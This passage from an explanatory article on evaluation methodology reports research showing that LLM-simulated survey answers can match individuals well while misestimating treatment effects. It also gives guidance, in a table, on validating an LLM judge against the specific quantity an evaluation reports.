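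Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in real data. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales from 0 to 100.

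| Method | Mean absolute error for individuals | Error in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression models fitted to human data | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |

The researchers then looked for better prompts using only data from people who had seen no message, as someone would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt with the lowest individual error gave the model real answers from six similar people. It reduced individual error to between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but increased the error in the effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of action, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their actions, reduced the error in the effect in eight of nine combinations but did not consistently reduce individual error.

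A very small mean absolute error would still be reassuring, because the error in the effect can't exceed the sum of the two groups' mean absolute errors. With errors of about 25 points in each group, that limit is 50 points, so it rules out almost nothing. Li and Ji found the same weak link between the two kinds of error in two further climate experiments, but they used small, older models, and results may differ on other topics.

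### Matching the measure to the decision

Lyu and Thompson recommend validating a judge on the quantity the evaluation will report. They tested this by choosing a judge on one half of their tasks and checking it on the other. Judges chosen for ordering pairs well misjudged the share of acceptable answers by 10.5 percentage points on average. Judges chosen for estimating that share well were off by 5.8 points and ordered pairs almost as accurately.

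| Decision | What to compare with human labels | Is a correlation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models | The models' average scores, and the judge's errors on each model | Yes, if it compares the models' averages, no outlier drives it and it is precise enough to separate close models |
| Pick the best answer to a prompt | Rankings within each prompt, ties, and the quality of the chosen answers | Often, if it is a within-prompt correlation and top scores are rarely tied |
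| Report a rate | Sensitivity and specificity, and the corrected rate with its interval | No, but it shows how many labels the judge can save |
| Apply a fixed cut-off | Misses and false alarms at that cut-off, and calibration near it | No |
| Estimate the effect of a change | Estimated and measured effects in comparable experiments | No, and neither is a low mean absolute error |
| Protect particular groups | The error in each group, with group sizes and intervals, and the worst-group error | No |
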